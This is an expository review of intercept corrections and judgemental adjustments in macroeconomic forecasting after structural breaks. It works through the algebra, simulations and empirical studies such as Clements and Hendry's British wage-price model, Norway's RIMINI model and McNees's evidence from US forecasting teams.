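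An equilibrium-correction model has no such protection. The inflation model is a simple example, because it can be rewritten as

change = (1 − f) × (mean − current value) + chance part

After the mean shifts, a model that assumes a constant mean keeps forecasting a return to the old one. Castle and colleagues show in their 2016 overview that this happens even if the model matched the economy exactly before the shift. By contrast, if the explanatory variables are measured as deviations from their means, a change in how strongly the forecast variable responds to them makes the errors more variable but does not bias the forecasts.

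A model in differences leaves out the long-run mean and adds average growth to the latest value. For a series without a trend, it gives the no-change forecast. Clements and Hendry show that this forecast is unbiased once the data have fully adjusted to the new mean. During the adjustment it is partly biased. In the one-variable model, its bias is f times the equilibrium-correction model's bias one quarter after the shift, f² times after two quarters, and so on towards zero. The uncorrected model's bias never shrinks.

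This protection adds only modestly to the forecast error when there is no shift. With f = 0.8 and no shift, the no-change forecast four quarters ahead has an MSFE of 3.3s², compared with 2.3s² for the model and 11.0s² for the model with a constant correction. The two robust methods give the same forecast when f is 0 but differ widely when the series is persistent. The no-change forecast moves by the amount that inflation has just moved. The corrected model extrapolates the last error into a climb to a new mean, which is right if the intercept has shifted but adds a large error if it has not.

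Differencing does not help if average growth has shifted. The bias in the level forecast then grows by the size of the shift each quarter. This is the case f = 1, where A equals h. Adding the last error at each of four steps removes the bias but raises the error variance from 4s² to 20s².

### Using several errors since the shift

A forecaster who waits can average the last m errors, which divides the variance of the correction by m. If all of them come from after the shift, averaging four lowers the break-even shift from one standard deviation to half of one. But errors from before the shift are unaffected by it, so if only one of the four comes from after the shift, the correction removes only a quarter of the bias.

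When the average covers the last four errors, the same rule applies at every horizon. In the first quarter after the shift, the average beats the last error only if the shift is below about 1.2 standard deviations. The limit rises to 1.7 in the second quarter and 3.5 in the third, and from the fourth quarter on the average is always better. Clements and Hendry found a similar trade-off in forecasts of British wages and prices, where averaging generally removed less of the bias but added less variance.

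Chevillon (2008), in *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, studied another way to use older errors. To forecast h quarters ahead, the forecaster adds the error from the forecast made h quarters ago for the current quarter. If there are at least h quarters of data since the shift, the old error contains the same bias A × d as the new one will, and adding it removes all of the bias. Otherwise some bias remains.

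This correction doubles V, as it did for the random walk. The one-variable model shows why the doubling does little harm. The four-quarter error equals the last one-quarter error plus 0.8 times the one before it, 0.64 times the one before that and 0.51 times the earliest. Adding this error to the new forecast is nearly the same as adding the average of the last four one-quarter errors at every step, with somewhat more weight on recent ones.

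The table compares the methods for a shift of two standard deviations, again with f = 0.8 and a horizon of four quarters. The entries are MSFEs in units of s², calculated without re-estimating the model.

| Quarters of data since the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Last error at every step | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
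| Average of last four errors at every step | 24.1 | 13.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Last four-quarter error, added once | 19.9 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| No-change forecast | 25.6 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Adding the last error to the forecast is the best method for only one quarter. By the second quarter the four-quarter error does slightly better, and after a year every method except leaving the forecast uncorrected beats adding the last error. Using the latest error alone at long horizons is therefore justified only if the shift is both large and very recent.

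Chevillon also tested corrections on 22 quarterly series for 1959–99, covering inflation, interest rates, industrial production and output in six large economies. He compared an ordinary model, iterated forward one quarter at a time, with a "direct" model that relates each value to the value h quarters earlier, and ran each with and without a correction. Over four horizons from 2 to 20 quarters, the corrected iterated model came first 40 times, the corrected direct model 31, the uncorrected direct model 13 and the uncorrected iterated model 4.

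These counts rest on averages of ratios of two methods' RMSFEs, and such averages mislead. If one method has twice the error of another in one period and half in the next, the two are equally good, yet the average ratio is 1.25 whichever method's error is the numerator. One of Chevillon's averages is 79, which suggests that some denominators were close to zero. The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for the size of the gain.

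The evidence on direct models without corrections is mixed. Chevillon's *Multistep Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts* (2016) reports that they are relatively robust to breaks and that their advantage grows with the horizon. In *Multi-step forecasting in the presence of breaks*, Hännikäinen simulated data that had breaks and were later revised, and found that the iterated model typically did best, especially when the breaks were small.

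### A shift that is still under way

Many shifts in the mean are gradual. When Britain first allowed interest on current accounts in 1984, for example, people took about two years to move their money. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) use a simple model of such a change in which the mean rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In their numerical example, the mean has risen by 0.18 after one period, 0.33 after two and 0.45 after three, and it eventually rises by 1.0. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.1.

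When the mean shifts gradually, the last error is always a little out of date, because the mean has moved again by the time the next outcome arrives. Adding the whole error after one period still reduces the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) from 0.118 to 0.042. After two periods, adding the latest error gives an MSFE of 0.035, while adding the average of the two errors gives 0.053. Averaging cuts the error variance from 2s² to 1.5s², but it includes an error from when the mean had hardly begun to move, and the extra bias raises the MSFE by more than the lower variance reduces it.

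Castle and colleagues conclude from this that the average should generally do worse than the latest error. That holds for their numbers, but in the same example the average does better once the standard deviation of the chance part exceeds about 0.22. They also tried to estimate the curve of the shift from the few periods available. In 10,000 simulated series, this was more accurate than the averaged correction within two periods of the break, but up to four periods after the break it was no better than the no-change forecast.

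Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, find that averaging over recent observations keeps most of the quick adaptation of no-change methods and lowers their extra variance, particularly at longer horizons. The result fits the arithmetic above, since the variance added by a noisy correction grows with A².

### What one error cannot reveal

A correction can only remove the bias from a shift that has already affected the data. If the intercept rises in the quarter after the forecast origin, the last error is only noise, and adding it at every step raises the variance by A²s² and leaves the bias unchanged. Differencing doesn't remove the bias either. In Clements and Hendry's algebra, when the shift comes after the origin, the differenced model has exactly the same bias as the equilibrium-correction model.

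A constant correction can also go wrong after an outlier. Suppose a one-off shock adds 0.5 points to inflation in the latest quarter, and f is again 0.8. The uncorrected model starts from the latest value, and its forecast correctly reduces the shock's effect to 0.2 points after a year. A constant correction adds the error again in every quarter, as if the intercept had changed, which raises the year-ahead forecast by another 1.5 points.

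If the 0.5 is a mistake in the published figure, the uncorrected year-ahead forecast is 0.2 too high and the corrected one is 1.7 too high. Castle and colleagues point out in the 2016 overview that a shift in the latest quarter looks exactly like a measurement error but calls for the opposite adjustment. A forecaster should move the forecast further towards the new figure if they suspect a shift, and back if they suspect a mistake.

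The next error helps to tell these cases apart. The table shows the average errors of the uncorrected one-variable model in two successive quarters:

| What happened | First error | Second error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shifted by 0.5 for good | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| One-off shock of 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Figure recorded 0.5 too high and never revised | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Intercept began to rise by 0.5 every quarter | +0.5 | +1.0 |

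Chance parts blur these patterns, but two large errors with the same sign are much stronger evidence of a lasting change than one.

Bewley and Yang (2006), in *A hybrid forecasting approach for piece-wise stationary time series*, build this uncertainty into the correction. They allow for a shift in the mean close to the forecast origin and treat its size and date as unknown, with probabilities that they update from the data. They choose the starting probabilities that make the observed series most likely. In their simulations, this hybrid compared favourably with both the uncorrected forecast and the standard corrections.

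A much simpler version shows why the approach can work. Suppose a forecaster believes that one error in ten contains a shift, that shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 3s, and that all distributions are normal. After seeing one error, the best correction is the probability that a shift has happened, multiplied by the shift's expected size:

| Size of the last error | Probability of a shift | Fraction of the error to add |
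|---|---|---|
| 1s | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2s | 18% | 0.16 |
| 3s | 67% | 0.60 |
| 4s | 98% | 0.88 |

The forecaster almost ignores ordinary errors but adds most of each very large one to the next forecast. With a fixed factor, the forecaster would have to add the same fraction of every error. The weakness of this approach is its assumption that shifts cause large errors more often than outliers do. A forecaster who allowed for occasional large one-off shocks would add much less of a 4s error.

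### Errors that keep growing

The last error is also too small a correction when the trend changes, because the errors keep growing. If prices start to rise by an extra 0.5 per cent a month, a forecast that extends the old trend line misses by 0.5 in the first month, 1.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Adding the last error always leaves the next one-step forecast 0.5 too low, and the shortfall grows with each further month ahead.

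Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a procedure for this case. When a forecast misses by a statistically significant amount, the forecaster adds a dummy variable that absorbs the error in that month only. Castle and colleagues call this an intercept correction, but unlike last-error adjustment it leaves the next forecast on the old trend. If that forecast misses by even more in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a new trend starting at the break, either a straight line or a logarithmic curve that rises more slowly over time, can replace the two dummies. If one can, the forecaster extends it until the next large miss.

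The method is a last-error adjustment with a factor above 1. With one error after the break, a straight-line trend implies adding twice the error to the next forecast, and the logarithmic curve implies adding 1.58 times the error. Castle and colleagues put the resulting MSFE at about s², but that leaves out the chance part of the single error that sets the slope. If we include it and ignore uncertainty about the old trend, the MSFE is about 3.5s² for the curve and 5s² for the straight line. After two errors, the straight line's MSFE falls to 2.8s². With only one error, the usual break-even rule applies, so the extra trend lowers the next MSFE only if the first error is expected to exceed one standard deviation.

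Their simulations used 80 observations before a change in trend and 10,000 repetitions. When the change in growth per period was at least four times the standard deviation of the random part, a test at the 1 per cent level detected it from the first error more than 90 per cent of the time. When the change was twice the standard deviation, detection took two errors. The new straight-line trend had better average accuracy over the next five periods than every alternative after one observation for large breaks and after two for moderate breaks. The dummy on its own did slightly worse than ignoring the break. When there was no break, adding a new trend made forecasts slightly less accurate, most of all after a single observation.

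Castle and colleagues applied the procedure to British consumer prices, starting with a trend fitted to monthly data from January 2010 to March 2021. These were the forecasts that followed each break:

- After misses in April and May 2021, they added a logarithmic curve, and the forecasts to September had an RMSFE of 0.15 per cent of the price level.
- After misses in October and November 2021, they added a straight line starting in August, and the RMSFE to March 2022 was 0.40 per cent.
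- After misses in April and May 2022, when energy prices surged, they added another curve. Forecasts for the months to September 2023 had an RMSFE of 0.47 per cent, and they followed annual inflation past its peak of over 9 per cent and part of the way down.
- After a miss in October 2023, they set the slope of a fourth trend from that one error. The slope was −0.0105, and re-estimating it with data to March 2024 gave −0.011.

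The procedure made seven large errors in three years, whereas the old trend would have failed continuously. But the old trend is a weak comparison, and the application does not show how much better the new trends did than adding the last error or assuming that prices would keep rising at their latest rate. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that part of the success in forecasting the fall in inflation was arithmetic. Annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, so the steep rises of 2022 were bound to drop out of the comparison during 2023. The researchers also knew how the whole episode had turned out, although each forecast used only data up to its origin.

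Adding the last error after a modest change in trend makes the published errors small and steady, which hides the growing pattern that would reveal the new trend. Castle and colleagues suggest that a forecasting agency publish the corrected forecast but also record the uncorrected one, and switch when the uncorrected errors reveal a new trend. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, extend the method to models with persistence, in which the effect of a break builds up gradually. They report that two or three periods are again enough to detect the change and revise the forecast.

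## Tests on econometric models after a known break

In the calculations so far, the analyst chooses the shift. The most detailed test of last-error adjustment on a real break is the British experiment in Clements and Hendry's 1996 paper.

### British wages and prices after 1979

The model has three equations, for hourly earnings, retail prices and the unemployment rate, all in logarithms. The wage and price equations pull their forecasts back towards an estimated long-run relationship. The unemployment equation explains only changes in unemployment and has no long-run term.

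Clements and Hendry estimated the model on quarterly data up to the end of 1979, shortly after Margaret Thatcher's government took office, and kept those estimates throughout. They forecast 1 to 12 quarters ahead from the last quarter of 1979, then repeated this from each later quarter until the data ended in early 1993. This gave 53 forecasts for one quarter ahead and 42 for twelve.

The old long-run relationship broke down in the 1980s. Wages fell further and further below the level it implied, but the model kept forecasting a recovery. One quarter ahead, its wage forecasts were on average 0.9 per cent too high and its price forecasts 0.4 per cent too low. At longer horizons, the excessive wage forecasts pushed up the price forecasts too. Twelve quarters ahead, the wage forecasts were 8.9 per cent too high and the price forecasts 5.5 per cent.

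The researchers then added the last error, or the average of the last four, either in every quarter of the forecast or in the first quarter only. They also ran a rival model in differences, which has no long-run relationship that could fail. The table gives RMSFEs in per cent, calculated from the means and standard deviations in the paper.

| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
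| **Wages** | | | | |
| No correction | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Last error, every quarter | 1.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Average of last four, every quarter | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Last error, first quarter only | 1.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| Model in differences | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| **Prices** | | | | |
| No correction | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Last error, every quarter | 1.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
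| Average of last four, every quarter | 0.8 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| Last error, first quarter only | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Model in differences | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

Every correction improved the forecasts one quarter ahead. For wages, adding the last error removed nearly all the bias and cut the standard deviation of the errors from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent. The formula for k = 1 implies that successive errors had a correlation of about 0.6, so the last error helped predict the next one beyond the average bias they shared.

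Twelve quarters ahead, adding the last error in every quarter made wage forecasts about 30 per cent less accurate and doubled the RMSFE for prices. Yet it removed most of the bias in both. Splitting the MSFE for wages into its two parts shows what happened:

| Wages, 12 quarters ahead | Squared bias | Error variance | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79 | 14 | 93 |
| Last error, every quarter | 10 | 149 | 159 |
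| Average of last four, every quarter | 17 | 64 | 81 |
| Model in differences | 49 | 8 | 57 |

The correction is added to an equation for wage or price growth, so its effect on the level builds up each quarter. The price equation's typical chance error was about 0.9 per cent. Adding one such error to price growth for twelve quarters moves the forecast price level by about 10 per cent, before counting any further effect through the model's lags. Averaging four errors reduced this noise enough to leave a small gain for wages, but not for prices.

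The correction did not reduce bias in every case. Four quarters ahead, the uncorrected price forecasts were changing from too low to too high and had almost no average error, so the correction had little bias to remove and raised the RMSFE from 3.4 to 4.3. Twelve quarters ahead, the corrected wage forecasts were still 3.2 per cent too high with the last error and 4.1 per cent too high with the average of four. The gap in Britain kept widening, unlike the single shift in the algebra, so an error measured at the origin understated the later errors.

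### Unemployment, and the choice of what to measure

Clements and Hendry also tried adding the last error to the unemployment equation in every quarter, and the MSFEs became much larger. They attribute this to the equation being entirely in differences. About three quarters of each change in unemployment carries over into the next quarter, so a constant correction changes the growth of unemployment by more each quarter, and all of these changes accumulate in the level. After twelve quarters, the forecast has moved by about 37 times the original error. The equation's typical error was 4 per cent, so a correction of that size would multiply or divide the forecast unemployment rate by more than four.

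The researchers therefore replaced the constant correction for unemployment with one that halves each quarter, which reduces the multiple from about 37 to about 8. In the results tabulated above, the every-quarter corrections do not change the unemployment equation, but they still reduced the RMSFE of unemployment forecasts twelve quarters ahead from 0.56 to 0.49 in logarithms. Unemployment in this model responds to wage growth, so lowering the wage forecasts also lowered the unemployment forecasts, which had been much too high.

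The paper's graphs add up the MSFEs of all three variables. Unemployment makes up about 96 per cent of the uncorrected total at twelve quarters, because a percentage error in the unemployment rate is usually far larger than one in wages or prices. Adding the last error to the wage and price equations in every quarter cut this total by 17 per cent, but it raised the MSFE for wages by about 70 per cent and quadrupled it for prices. Constant corrections work well at long horizons in the graphs, but most of the improvement is in unemployment.

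Rankings can also change when forecasts are judged on growth rates instead of levels. Suppose one method underestimates price growth by 0.5 points in each of four quarters, while another misses by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The first has the lower MSFE for growth, 0.25 against 1, but after four quarters its price level is 2 per cent too low, while the other method's is exactly right. In the British experiment, correcting only the first quarter was less useful for changes than for levels, because later levels keep much of the improvement but forecasts of later growth hardly change.

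### How far the British result carries

Every row uses the same model, data and forecast origins, so the experiment compares the corrections fairly, and differences between the rows come from the corrections. It is much weaker evidence of how often a forecaster would need one. Clements and Hendry chose the example because Grayham Mizon had shown in 1995 that models of this kind failed after 1979 if their long-run relationship was estimated on earlier data. When Clements and Hendry estimated the relationship on data up to 1993, which no forecaster in 1979 had, a similar model easily passed the usual tests of forecast failure.

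Two other features limit the result. A working forecaster would have re-estimated the model at some point in thirteen years, leaving less for the correction to fix. The 42 twelve-quarter forecasts also overlap so much that they cover only about four separate three-year periods. The algebra predicts the large increase in variance, but the exact horizon at which the corrections stop helping could easily differ in another period.

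### A working model in an ordinary upswing

In *Error-correction versus differencing in macroeconometric forecasting* (1998), Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen tested a model that had not already failed. Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, was using this quarterly model, called RIMINI, to make forecasts. Of its 205 equations, 26 described economic behaviour and contained long-run relationships. The researchers estimated the whole model on data up to 1991 and forecast 1992–94, when the Norwegian economy was recovering.

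The study compared RIMINI with four rival models in differences, without adding explicit corrections. Models in differences adjust automatically to past shifts in the mean, much as a last-error correction does. One rival was RIMINI with its long-run terms deleted, and another was a version whose 26 equations were rebuilt without those terms. The other two forecast each variable from its own past, and the simpler one assumed that annual growth would not change.

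The table counts how often each method had the lowest RMSFE across 43 variables. Ties count for both methods.

| Forecast period | RIMINI | Rebuilt in differences | Long-run terms deleted | Own past values | Constant annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 quarters, 1992–94 | 24 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 quarters, 1992 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 quarters, 1993 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 quarters, 1994 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

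Over three years, RIMINI was clearly the best. Over one year, the assumption of constant annual growth ranked first more often in 1992 and 1994, although RIMINI ranked first or second more often than any rival in all three years. Eitrheim and colleagues conclude that the protection from differencing helps most at short horizons, and that the harm from leaving out long-run information outweighs it at longer ones.

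In Britain, the model in differences was still more accurate after twelve quarters. The results probably differ because the British long-run relationship had broken, while the Norwegian ones had mostly held. RIMINI's consumer price equation, for example, passed tests for stability over 1992–94. Its forecasts of annual inflation for those years had an RMSFE of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the rebuilt version.

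For the interest rate on bank loans, the more accurate model changed within a year. RIMINI's forecasts from the start of 1993 ran too high, with an RMSFE of 0.35 percentage points. The rebuilt version, which started from the latest changes in the rate, had an RMSFE of 0.17. A year later RIMINI's forecasts were accurate again, with an RMSFE of 0.10, while the rebuilt version's was 0.32. The shift had been temporary, so the rebuilt version, which treats every recent change as lasting, did worse once the shift had passed.

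The rebuilt version also kept its inflation errors from affecting its unemployment forecasts, a gain that the algebra for one variable can't show. It forecast inflation badly, yet its three-year forecasts of unemployment had an RMSFE of 0.2 points against RIMINI's 0.5. In RIMINI, an inflation error reaches unemployment through the real exchange rate and household wealth, and the rebuilt version has no such links.

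These counts overstate the evidence. The 43 variables overlap (wage costs appear six times), and all the forecasts come from one upswing. The researchers gave the large models the actual values of foreign demand, government spending and other variables determined outside the model, which forecasters would not have had at the time. Norges Bank also did not publish raw RIMINI forecasts. As the paper notes, forecasters in practice correct the equations for shifts they have already seen, so the comparison leaves out the method most relevant here.

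Some forecasts may not need correcting even after a break. *Forecast Robustness in Macroeconometric Models* (2017) identifies cases in which a break elsewhere in the economy leaves a variable's average forecast error unchanged, and finds that these cases fit the record of a medium-sized econometric model. Researchers expect such cases to be rare.

### Money demand after the 1984 Banking Act

The case for correcting is strongest when the break is very large. Hendry and Mizon (2001) write in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* that many econometric equations have typical errors of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the variable's level, so they expect any shift in the mean above 2 per cent to favour a method in differences at short horizons. When Britain allowed interest on current accounts, holdings of M1, the narrow measure of money that includes those accounts,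 rose by more than 40 per cent in about two years, or over 4 per cent a quarter.

A money-demand model estimated before the change failed badly because it still measured the cost of holding money by the full interest rate on other assets. Re-estimating it each quarter did not fix this. Castle and colleagues show in their 2008 paper that the estimated pull towards the long-run relationship fell from 0.10 a quarter before the break to 0.05 in the full sample, so the model tracked the data better only by becoming more like a model in differences.

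They compared two remedies, re-estimating each quarter and forecasting up to eight quarters ahead. One was an intercept correction to the money equation, based on the first two quarters of 1985. The other changed the interest-rate term to include the new interest on current accounts, with a weight that rose as people learned about it. They had to estimate the speed of learning from the data, which at first they could not do reliably. Their estimates of the two learning parameters in early 1985 were 86 and 29, compared with 3.2 and 0.7 in the full sample, so they set the weight to zero until the second quarter of 1985.

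Once available, the learning adjustment cut the RMSFE by 55 per cent. The intercept correction did better at first, but the learning model overtook it after three quarters. The correction needed no explanation of the break, but it could not forecast the rest of a gradual change. The researchers already knew from earlier work what caused the break and what shape the learning curve should take, so a forecaster in 1985 would probably have needed longer to build the learning model.

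### Borrowing an error from an earlier episode

All these corrections rely on a break that has already shown up in the errors. Stevanović tested a correction for use before that happens. His forecast for 2021 used data up to December 2020, when recent errors did not yet show the rise in inflation. Adding the errors from 1978 and 1979 raised the average forecast from about 3.5 per cent to 6.83 per cent, close to the actual average of 6.93 per cent.

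He argues that a forecaster could have chosen this analogy in real time, because in December 2020 supply chains were under record pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. Corrections based on the 1970s also beat unadjusted forecasts for eight other US price indices, but those indices all rose in the same surge, so they add little independent evidence. He chose 1978–79 after the event. The test also doesn't show how often the same warning signs would have led a forecaster to add three points for a surge that never came.

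## What forecasting teams gained by adjusting their models

In the tests so far, researchers applied a fixed rule to a model they ran themselves. Forecasting teams, by contrast, can adjust any equation by any amount and for any reason. To measure how these adjustments affected accuracy, someone has to rerun the forecast without them. That requires both the team's model and a record of every adjustment, which teams rarely release together.

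### How a team adjusts its model

A large model contains identities and behavioural equations. Identities hold exactly, such as GDP being the sum of consumption, investment and other spending. Behavioural equations are estimates, for example of how household spending responds to income, so these are the ones teams adjust. In each past quarter, a behavioural equation has a residual, the gap between the actual figure and the equation's figure. The team has to choose the residuals for future quarters, and any nonzero residual it chooses is an add factor.

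An add factor is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the adjustment corrects for past errors. For example, if the spending equation's recent forecasts were 0.5 per cent too low, an add factor of 0.8 per cent may combine 0.5 for that error with 0.3 for an expected tax cut.

Teams can also fix the path of a variable, perhaps to match a monthly indicator, and solve for the residuals that produce it. They often start a new forecasting round with the old residuals and change them only where the results look implausible, so an adjustment can remain after the error that prompted it has gone.

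Surrey and Ormerod, two forecasters at Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, describe their forecasts as a blend of formal equations and judgements about how those equations have behaved recently and will behave next. They admit that forecasters had written a good deal about their models but little about the "rather flexible way" they used them. The Bank of England's *Report on modelling and forecasting at the BoE* describes the same mixture. The Bank's technical adjustments reflected both the equations' past performance and anticipated difficulties.

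In *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a review of the American and British record, Fildes and Stekler (1999) list four reasons for adjusting a model. An equation may have broken down since the team estimated it, a coefficient may have changed, the latest data may be wrong, or monthly figures may already show something the quarterly model can't. Only the first two are reasons to add the last error to a new forecast.

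### Rerunning British forecasts

The Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick archived British forecasts together with their assumptions and adjustments. *The role of judgement in macroeconomic forecasting* (Turner, 1990) examined two forecasts for the UK economy, one from the National Institute and one from the London Business School. Most adjustments had little effect, but a few had major effects and explained part of the difference between the two forecasts. Turner concluded that publishing an account of the important ones would not take much space. The finding doesn't show whether those adjustments made the forecasts more accurate.

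Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, looked at accuracy, using forecasts that four independent groups had published over four years, 1984–8. Removing the adjustments is not enough to isolate the model's own error, because a forecast also depends on the team's assumptions about variables outside the model, such as the oil price. A researcher can run the model with or without the adjustments, and with either the assumed values or the actual ones. Suppose inflation came out at 5.0 per cent and the four runs gave these forecasts:

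| | Actual oil price | Oil price the team assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjustments | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| With adjustments | 4.6 | 4.4 (published) |

The model's own error is 1.2 points. The adjustments remove 0.8 of it and the wrong oil price adds 0.2, which leaves the published error of 0.6. To judge the adjustments alone, the researcher should compare runs with the same oil price, such as those that gave 3.6 and 4.4.

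Wallis and Whitley found that the adjustments contributed substantially to accuracy. The published forecasts usually beat the unadjusted model, even when the model was given the actual values of the outside variables, which no forecaster could have known. A good part of the gain came from adjustments that brought the model back in line with the data at the start of the forecast period. This is the closest the British evidence comes to isolating last-error adjustment, because a model that is out of line at the start has recent errors. But monthly data on the current quarter also help to bring a model into line, so not all of that gain can be attributed to using past errors.

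The comparison with actual values can also make the adjustments look more useful than they were. Fildes and Stekler report that several studies found forecasts got worse when actual values replaced the assumed ones. They infer that teams use their assumptions to steer the forecast. For example, a team that thinks its model predicts too much growth can assume weak world trade instead of adjusting an equation. Rerunning the model with actual trade figures removes that judgement as well.

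Adjustments also bring competing forecasts closer together. Fildes and Stekler report that the raw forecasts of rival models differ from one another more than the published forecasts do. Clements (1995), in *Rationality and the Role of Judgement in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, found that adjustments tended to improve accuracy and seemed to reduce how much model-based forecasts varied over time. Clements also found little sign that the published forecasts were too smooth, as they might be if the forecasters were simply avoiding large revisions.

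All of these results rest on little data. Clements and Hendry complain that studies of this kind, including the two from the Bureau, covered few forecasts, typically fewer than three. That is too few to estimate an error variance, and last-error adjustment does harm by raising that variance.

### Four American forecasters

The largest comparison comes from the United States. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, first compared four well-known forecasters who adjusted their models with modellers who did not. The adjusters' average root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) for output and prices was 20 per cent below that of a set of simple time-series equations one quarter ahead, and 9 per cent below it four quarters ahead. Against a larger statistical model, their unemployment forecasts were 20 per cent more accurate one quarter ahead but had an RMSFE 42 per cent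 higher seven quarters ahead. These differences reflect the quality of the models as well as the value of the adjustments.

McNees therefore obtained forecasts from a different group of four teams that had kept both their published figures and the figures their models gave without discretionary changes. The data covered 21 variables over three years, with 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. Even the unadjusted forecasts took past errors into account, because each team had generated them with a fixed rule for projecting recent residuals, which McNees counts as part of the model. His results show what discretion added to this mechanical correction, but not whether the correction itself helped.

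Discretion improved 62 per cent of the one-quarter forecasts. It also lowered the RMSFE in 54 of the 71 combinations of forecaster and variable, so frequent small gains were not hiding a few large losses. Four quarters ahead it lowered the RMSFE in 48 of the 71, and eight quarters ahead in 45. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that the adjustments improved, for some of the variables:

| Variable | 1 quarter ahead | 4 | 8 |
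|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90 | 77 | 60 |
| Consumer prices | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Unemployment rate | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| GNP price index | 59 | 72 | 85 |
| Real GNP | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Exports | 63 | 47 | 30 |
| Change in inventories | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| Imports | 36 | 28 | 44 |
| All 21 variables | 62 | 57 | 58 |

Adjusting the models improved forecasts of short-term interest rates the most, but this gain had little to do with past errors. Forecasters could look up interest rates every day, while their models used quarterly averages, so they already knew the rates for part of the quarter they were forecasting. For real GNP, adjustments helped only slightly more often than they hurt one quarter ahead. At four and eight quarters ahead, they lowered the RMSFE for only one of the four teams.

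McNees reports how often the adjustments helped, but not how much they cut the RMSFE. We can roughly estimate the cut if we assume that the adjustments and the remaining errors are both normally distributed around zero, and that the adjustments are the right size on average. On those assumptions, improving 55 per cent of forecasts, as for real GNP, corresponds to cutting the RMSFE by about 5 per cent, and improving 76 per cent, as for consumer prices, corresponds to cutting it by more than half. Each of these shares comes from about 50 forecasts, so the estimates are only orders of magnitude.

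Adjustments hurt import forecasts most, raising the RMSFE at every horizon for all three teams that forecast imports. McNees points out that reliable figures for imports and inventories did not exist when the first GNP estimate came out, and suggests that forecasters would have done better to trust their models until the data arrived. But the timing of data does not fully explain where adjustments helped, since they improved 74 per cent of forecasts of corporate profits, for which data come late, and only 56 per cent of forecasts of the money stock, for which data came out weekly.

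McNees calls the overall gain statistically significant because the sample of 841 forecasts is large. But the forecasts cover at most 13 quarters, and an unexpected change in the economy causes errors for all four teams and in many of the 21 variables at once. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 841, and the forecasts for four and eight quarters ahead also overlap.

### Adjustments that were too large

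McNees sorted the one-quarter adjustments by their direction and size:

| Adjustment compared with the model's error | Share of forecasts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 26% | Worse |
| Right direction, too small | 46% | Better |
| Too large, but less than twice the error | 17% | Better |
| More than twice the error | 11% | Worse |

A smaller adjustment, or none, would have been better in 54 per cent of cases, and McNees concludes that forecasters were too aggressive. That share is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a forecaster who always adjusted by exactly the expected error would find the adjustment too large about half the time. The unforeseeable part of the error is as likely to be negative as positive.

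In a more informative test, McNees estimated the fraction of each team's adjustment to each variable that would have given the lowest MSFE. This fraction is the counterpart of the best correction factor k*. One quarter ahead, 32 of the fractions were significantly below 1 and 13 were significantly above it. He used a very lenient 50 per cent confidence level, at which about 18 on each side would be significant by chance if every true fraction were 1, so only the number below 1 was higher than expected. At the stricter 90 per cent level, McNees calls the prevalence of over-adjustment "overwhelming". The teams would have gained by applying only part of their adjustments.

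Fildes and Stekler suggest that American forecasters may have overcompensated for their last error in 1978–79. They had badly misjudged the date of the 1973–75 recession, which followed an oil shock. When a second oil shock came, many predicted a recession that did not arrive, although output did fall in two quarters. This is one possible reading of a single episode, but it illustrates how forecasters can add back a past error without writing any number into an equation.

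### How strong is the case for intervention?

In their summary, Fildes and Stekler write that the evidence "unequivocally favors" judgemental adjustment. They are more cautious in the main text, where they describe the American evidence on adjustments, including McNees's, as "weakly in their favor" and note that the adjustments were not the best possible. The British studies and a 1993 study of the University of Michigan's model gave more positive results. The cautious wording fits the numbers better, because adjusted forecasts beat unadjusted ones in most comparisons, but only by a small margin for real GNP, and they did worse for imports.

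The comparisons may also overstate how much adjustment can improve a good model. McNees notes that adjustments are worth most when the forecaster is especially astute or the model especially poor. A team that knows an equation is failing can leave it unrepaired and correct its forecasts with an add factor, so the unadjusted forecasts come from a model that nobody meant to use that way. According to the Bank of England's report, work on a new model may have drawn resources away from the old one, and the Bank made only small changes to failing equations. In such cases, repairing the equation might have improved the forecasts as much as the add factor did, or more.

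Fildes and Stekler conclude that nobody can fully separate a model's accuracy from the judgement of the people running it. They also report that by 1999 the Bureau no longer had funding to examine the British forecasting record, because the funder expected the work to be of limited academic interest.

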